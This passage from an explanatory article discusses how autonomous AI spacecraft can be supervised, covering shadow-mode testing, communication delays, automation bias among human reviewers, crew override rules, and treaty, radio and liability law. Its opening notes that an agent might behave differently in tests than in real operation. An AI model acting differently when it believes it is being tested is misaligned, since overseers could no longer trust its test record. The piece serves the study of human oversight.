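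An agent may also behave differently in a test if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. It might be less careful in a simulator than with what it believes is a real spacecraft, or more careful. Either difference would make simulated trials a poor guide to its work in flight.

Shadow mode can reduce this problem for an agent that works on the ground. The agent can receive the same telemetry, documents and deadlines as the human planners and write a complete plan each day, while the mission uses the humans' plan. Engineers can run both plans through the digital twin and investigate every serious difference. About ten months of daily plans without a serious error would show, at 95 percent confidence, that no more than 1 percent of the agent's plans contain one. This assumes that the days are independent and that the model stays the same, so the count has to start again if the mission switches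 to a newer model.

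## Who supervises the AI, and who answers for what it does?

A planner that has passed its tests will still make mistakes, so a mission has to decide who supervises it and how closely. Distance rules out some kinds of supervision. Others catch few mistakes because the checkers are rushed or trust the software too much. If the software damages another country's satellite, the satellite's owner has to rely on treaties written in the 1960s and 1970s, when people on the ground made nearly all the decisions.

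### Before, during and after an action

People can approve an action before the spacecraft carries it out, intervene while it is happening, or review it afterward. Intervening depends most on the radio link. It works only if

time until harm > wait for a contact + two-way delay + time to decide.

In a hypothetical case, a stuck heater will drain a spacecraft's battery in three hours, the communications link is already open, and engineers need 30 minutes to choose a response. Even when Mars is farthest from Earth, a command reaches a spacecraft there after about 74 minutes, in time to save the battery. At Saturn, the round-trip signal delay alone is typically more than two and a half hours, so the command arrives too late.

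| Location | Two-way delay | Approve each action first? | Intervene during an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | A fraction of a second | Yes, during contacts | Yes, during contacts |
| Moon | About 2.6 seconds | Yes, if the action can wait a few seconds | Yes for driving, but not in the last seconds of a landing |
| Mars | 6–44 minutes | Only a few actions a day | Only if the problem develops slowly |
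| Saturn | 2.2–3.1 hours | Only a few actions a day | Only if the problem takes many hours |
| Neptune | About 8 hours | One or two a day | Only if the problem takes most of a day |

Soviet crews drove two Lunokhod rovers on the Moon from Earth in the early 1970s. At 2 kilometers per hour, a rover moves only about 1.4 meters in the time a radio signal takes to travel to the Moon and back.

On Mars missions, people mostly approve limits instead of single actions. When Perseverance's team approves a plan for the Onboard Planner, it approves a huge number of ways the rover's day could go, but it has simulated only one of them.

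People can review a spacecraft's actions afterward at any distance, but only if it sends enough data, which AstroForge's Odin did not. Before a risky action, a spacecraft should therefore transmit what its sensors measured, what it is about to do and which alternatives it rejected. If it is then lost, investigators at least have that record.

### Does human approval catch mistakes?

On a sol when Perseverance's engineers send 1,000 commands, a reviewer with two hours would have about 7 seconds for each. The team can manage this because many commands come from sequences it has used before, and software checks the commands against the flight rules.

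AI could make reviewers' shortage of time worse by producing plans faster. Suppose 2 percent of plans have a serious flaw. A team that reviews one plan a day and catches 90 percent of the flawed ones lets through 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 a day, or one every 500 days. If an agent delivers 50 plans a day for a fleet of spacecraft, and hurried reviewers catch only half of the flawed ones, they let through 50 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5 a day, or one every two days. This pressure is strongest for fleets, and Halliwell (2026) warns in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* that growing constellations are becoming harder for people to run.

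Reviewers with plenty of time can still fail because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without checking it, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed simulated flight tasks using gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students with the aid responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

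Professional pilots make these errors too. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning that no other instrument confirmed. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They checked too little of the evidence behind its diagnoses, and some, mainly those who had checked least, followed it when it was wrong. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of the evidence, but still not all of it.

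Adding a second reviewer may not reduce errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong advice from an automated aid or to miss problems the aid had missed. Training about automation bias reduced only the tendency to follow wrong advice.

These experiments are old, and most participants had minutes or less to react. Mission planners have hours, a simulator and colleagues whose job is to find mistakes, so they probably do better. JPL's drivers did correct Claude's route between the sand ripples. But that was a closely watched first trial, and it would be more informative to know how carefully they would check the two-hundredth route after 199 good ones.

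A mission can measure how well reviewers catch flaws by planting known ones in some plans and counting how many they find, as long as someone removes any they miss before the uplink. If they find 18 of 20, their true catch rate is probably between 68 and 99 percent. The team could also have drivers sketch their own route before they see the model's. Doing this every day would use up much of the time JPL hopes to save, but doing it on randomly chosen days would take less time and still keep the drivers in practice.

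### Keeping the skill to take over

Practice matters because people who only supervise lose some of the skills they need in an emergency. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). With the automation switched off, the pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Supervising a spacecraft requires mostly these mental skills, which suggests that a lack of practice could harm its operators' performance more than it harms pilots'.

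In June 1997, the cosmonaut Vasily Tsibliyev was steering a Progress cargo ship toward the Mir space station by remote control when it hit the station and punctured one of its modules. Lack of practice was one of several causes. Tsibliyev had left Earth more than four months earlier, and an attempt at the same maneuver in March had gone wrong. He also had no reliable measurement of the ship's distance and could hardly make it out against the Earth in the camera picture.

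Perseverance's team still sometimes plans by the old method out of caution, which also gives it practice. Missions that never had an old method would have to schedule such practice.

### How much supervision is enough?

JPL's engineers argue that a mission can trust an autonomous system if the designers limit what it may do, test it thoroughly and train the people who work with it. Their best evidence is the Onboard Planner's record on Mars. But the planner follows rules that people wrote, and its mistakes usually mean losing only an observation, so its record doesn't necessarily justify trusting a neural network, or trusting an autonomous system with a landing.

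NASA wants people to validate the output of generative AI. In the TechTarget interview, Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief AI officer, calls human judgment, validation and reproducibility essential, and adds that AI "cannot be held responsible for safety." This fits JPL's position because the language models NASA uses for planning run on the ground, where someone can check a plan before sending it to the spacecraft. The two positions would conflict if NASA put a language model in charge of a spacecraft too far away for anyone to check its plans in time.

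AstroForge wants to eliminate ground commands. According to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*, its reasons are that communications are limited, ground stations are expensive and missions need specialist teams, and that these problems grow with the number of spacecraft. Clubic cites NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission to the asteroid Bennu, for which about a hundred operators worked in eight-hour shifts. AstroForge's Autonomy-1 spacecraft is to operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun, and send data to Earth.

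The cost argument is a good reason to send fewer routine commands, but a much weaker reason to give up emergency commands, because a receiver and occasional antenna time cost far less than a hundred operators. Wall reports that the company will fly Autonomy-1 in Earth orbit, where autonomy is needed least. That is a sensible place for a first test, but it won't show how the software performs during the long communication gaps and in the unfamiliar conditions of deep space.

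Tremper (2026) took the opposite view in a July Science News article, *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, arguing that AI isn't yet intelligent enough to navigate the unknown and keep human travelers safe. A September version for younger readers, *AI ... in space!*, describes real AI as too finicky and prone to mistakes to run an entire ship. This is a fair description of flights so far, since no learned system has run a whole mission, let alone one with people on board. The argument is less convincing against narrower uses, such as choosing rocks or scheduling a rover's day, where automated systems have worked for years. AI is also improving quickly, although evidence from flights accumulates much more slowly.

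Popular Science's *AI labels a lot of stuff as alien life* describes an experiment at Michigan State University in which Ankit Gupta and Christoph Adami trained a neural network on tens of thousands of simple digital organisms, some of which could copy themselves. The network distinguished those that could from those that couldn't almost perfectly. The researchers then altered sequences of computer code step by step and could always get the network to mistake one for life, in some cases after only about 150 small changes. They were trying to fool the network, and natural samples aren't designed to do that, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors would happen on a mission. Adami concludes that people need an independent way to check the AI's work, which Popular Science points out would be much harder on a rover or probe.

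A spacecraft that finds a suspected sign of life can simply send the raw data and wait. That suggests supervision should depend on the action. Any action that can wait and can't be undone, such as using the last clean sample tube, should require human approval. When there is no time to ask, people can only approve limits on what the AI may do beforehand and study the record of what it did later.

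### When people are on board

A crew on board can intervene without any radio delay, and NASA requires spacecraft to allow this. Before a spacecraft may carry NASA astronauts, the agency must certify that it meets the *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems*, last reissued in full in 2017. The crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft where necessary to carry out the mission or to prevent a catastrophe or an abort. The crew must also be able to override the automation, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

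The crew must be able to steer the spacecraft by hand as well. NASA allows an exception during the climb through the atmosphere if structural and heating limits leave too little margin for manual control to help. The spacecraft must also be easy to fly, with a score of 3 or better on the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate handling from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable).

These rules proved useful in June 2024, when several thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner approached the International Space Station. The astronaut Butch Wilmore took manual control and held the spacecraft in position. Controllers on Earth got most of the failed thrusters working again, and the automated system then completed the docking. This would have been difficult for the crew, the controllers or the software alone.

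These rules do not forbid a neural network from steering, but its designers would have to give the crew a way to take over, and the crew would have to recognize when to use it. An override is of little use if the network's output indicates that everything is normal and the crew has no independent instrument to check it against.

On a voyage to Mars, the crew couldn't rely on quick help from the ground. TechTarget reports that a NASA laboratory that studies such missions has put the loss of ground support in its most serious risk category, "code red". Onboard AI could do some of the ground controllers' work, but the astronauts would then depend on it most in the situations where they are least able to check its advice.

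### Continuing supervision and the off switch

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic rule for a spacecraft without a crew. It makes governments responsible for their countries' activities in space, including those of private companies, which need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The treaty doesn't define supervision. It could mean that the government oversees the company through license conditions, reports and inspections, or that someone must be able to control the spacecraft at all times.

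The stricter reading is hard to defend, because Mars missions lose contact whenever the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and nobody regards this as a breach. A looser reading has limits too, since a government that can discover a problem but not correct it is only monitoring the mission. A company that deliberately gives up the power to intervene therefore has a weaker case than one that temporarily loses contact.

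The international Radio Regulations, which bind nearly every country, are more specific. To prevent interference, a spacecraft must have a device that lets the ground switch off its transmissions immediately by command when the regulations require it. In April 2010, Intelsat's Galaxy 15 satellite stopped responding to commands but kept transmitting, and drifted past other satellites that used the same frequencies. The operators of those satellites had to work around it until December, when its battery ran down and its electronics restarted.

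AstroForge has said that it will not send Autonomy-1 any commands, but it has not said that the spacecraft will be unable to receive them. NASA built DART without that ability. The table compares a spacecraft that has no receiver with one whose receiver obeys only a command to stop transmitting.

| Rule | No command receiver | Receiver for "stop transmitting" only |
|---|---|---|
| International Radio Regulations | Breaks the rule | Meets the rule if the command works at once |
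| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | The government can watch but can't correct anything | The government can silence the radio but not stop a maneuver |
| NASA's rules for crewed flight | Very unlikely to pass, because they also require remote control where safety depends on it | Very unlikely to pass, for the same reason |
| Liability Convention | Not forbidden, but could be evidence of carelessness | Same, though less so if the engine can't cause much harm |

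A timer would not satisfy the international radio rule, because it can't stop interference immediately. The better design would add a few emergency commands, such as ones to stop the engine and enter safe mode. The company could still complete the whole mission without using them, which would demonstrate autonomy just as well.

Another reason for a spacecraft in Earth orbit to accept data from the ground is that warnings about other objects usually come from there, as they do for Starlink's automated avoidance system. If Autonomy-1 accepts no data at all, it will have to detect other satellites with its own sensors or rely entirely on them to avoid a collision, which they can do only if it stays on a predictable path or announces its maneuvers well in advance.

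### Who gives permission?

In the United States, several agencies each approve part of a mission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses the launch and reviews what is on the rocket, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses cameras that photograph the Earth. No agency has had clear authority over the other things a private spacecraft does in orbit or beyond. In August 2025, a presidential order required the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorize missions that fall into this gap.

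The radio license therefore has more influence than one might expect. AstroForge described its experimental license for Odin as approval for the flight as well as for communications, and its chief executive told Payload that the license was "our last gate to fly." The company also said the license would allow "operational oversight" of Odin in flight. A license for a spacecraft that nobody commands would have to rely on some other kind of oversight. Experimental licenses have their own rules, but the FCC's long-standing rule for ordinary commercial satellites is looser than the international one because it accepts a timer or a limited battery life as a way to end transmissions.

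The European Union is trying to replace its members' separate national rules with a single law, the EU Space Act. The proposal dates from June 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report on the EU Space Act* (2026), and covers cybersecurity, sustainability and safety, including collision risk. On November 19, 2026, the European Parliament's industry committee approved its version by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, and backed talks with the member states, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*.

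*One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (WH Partners, 2026) explains that, under one of the committee's changes, some applications would count as approved if an authority missed its deadline. This would protect companies from slow regulators. But an unusual spacecraft takes longer to assess than a familiar one, so an autonomous mission is the kind of application that could pass without a decision. The committee allows exceptions, and new kinds of autonomy would be a good candidate for one.

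The member states' own proposed changes to the Act would leave out companies that provide collision-avoidance services, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Automated satellites depend on the warnings they receive, so this would exempt an important part of the system. Organizations such as ESA would also have no direct duties under the Act without a separate agreement, though they would still have to register and hold a certificate to provide data or services in the EU.

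The Act is not yet law. In May 2026, every member state still had formal reservations, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)*. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's space commissioner, was hoping for a deal in the second half of the year, according to Agence Europe's *member states note progress on space act*. LSDI's *EU Space Act, Urso incontra Kubilius* reports that when Kubilius met an Italian minister on December 3, the two sides were still negotiating and announced no final text. The next day, the member states reached a common position on a different law, about the EU's space agency, according to Europa Press' *Los 27 acuerdan mejorar la capacidad de respuesta ante amenazas*.

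The United States opposes the EU's rules for foreign satellites. UNN's *US opposed the EU's new space law* reports that about a dozen US officials met European diplomats in Brussels on the day of the committee vote and objected that American space law makes no such demands on foreign companies. If the EU gives way, an American spacecraft without ground control might have to satisfy only American rules, even if it flies among European satellites.

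### Who is at fault after a collision?

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state has to pay for damage its spacecraft causes on the ground in another country, even if nobody made a mistake. If the spacecraft hits another country's satellite in space, the launching state pays only if the damage was its own fault or the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible." A launching state is any state that launches the spacecraft, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or launch site, so there may be several. The convention doesn't cover damage to a launching state's own citizens. If two American companies' satellites collided after American launches, the companies would have to settle the matter under American law.

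Software is not a person and can't be at fault, so the injured state has to find a human decision behind the maneuver. That would be easy if the engineers had changed the navigation software shortly before launch and skipped the tests, as DART's engineers did, and fairly easy if an operator had ignored repeated warnings.

A collision between two automated satellites would be harder to judge. If the satellite that maneuvered without warning in October 2025 had hit the Starlink satellite in its way, the state responsible for the Starlink satellite could have argued that the other operator caused the danger by keeping its plan secret. The other side could have replied that no treaty clearly requires operators to publish their plans. Detailed rules such as those in the EU's proposal could help, because breaking one would be good evidence of fault.

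The hardest case is one in which engineers trained a neural network on a wide range of encounters, tested it well and added a safety monitor, but it still chose a maneuver that nobody could have predicted. One argument is that the operator should answer for that choice as if it were the operator's own, since the operator decided to use the network and benefits from it. But this would make operators pay for damage in space without fault, a rule the Liability Convention reserves for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight. The more natural reading is that the victim gets nothing unless someone was careless in designing, testing, licensing or supervising the spacecraft.

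The convention doesn't define carelessness. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

Suppose it costs $500,000 to add an emergency receiver and keep someone ready to use it, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would prevent a collision. If the other satellite is worth $100 million, the expected loss is $100,000. That is less than the $500,000 cost, so leaving out the receiver isn't careless. If the other object is a $1 billion space telescope, the expected loss is $1 million, and leaving out the receiver is careless. These figures are invented, and an international commission wouldn't have to use this test. The probability is also the figure that engineers know least about for a new kind of spacecraft.

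There is almost no precedent. The best-known claim under the convention arose in 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, crashed and scattered radioactive debris over Canada. The Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million Canadian dollars, and Canada didn't have to prove fault because the damage was on the ground. In 2009 a working American satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a dead Russian one, and neither government brought a claim. If states can't agree, they can set up a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that beforehand.

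An injured state would also need evidence, most of which the other operator holds. If a neural network chose the maneuver, experts can reproduce the decision only if the operator kept the exact version of the network and the sensor data it received. Even then, they may not find out why the network chose it. Regulators could make keeping those records a condition of the license, and require the spacecraft to transmit them before each maneuver because it may be unable to afterward.
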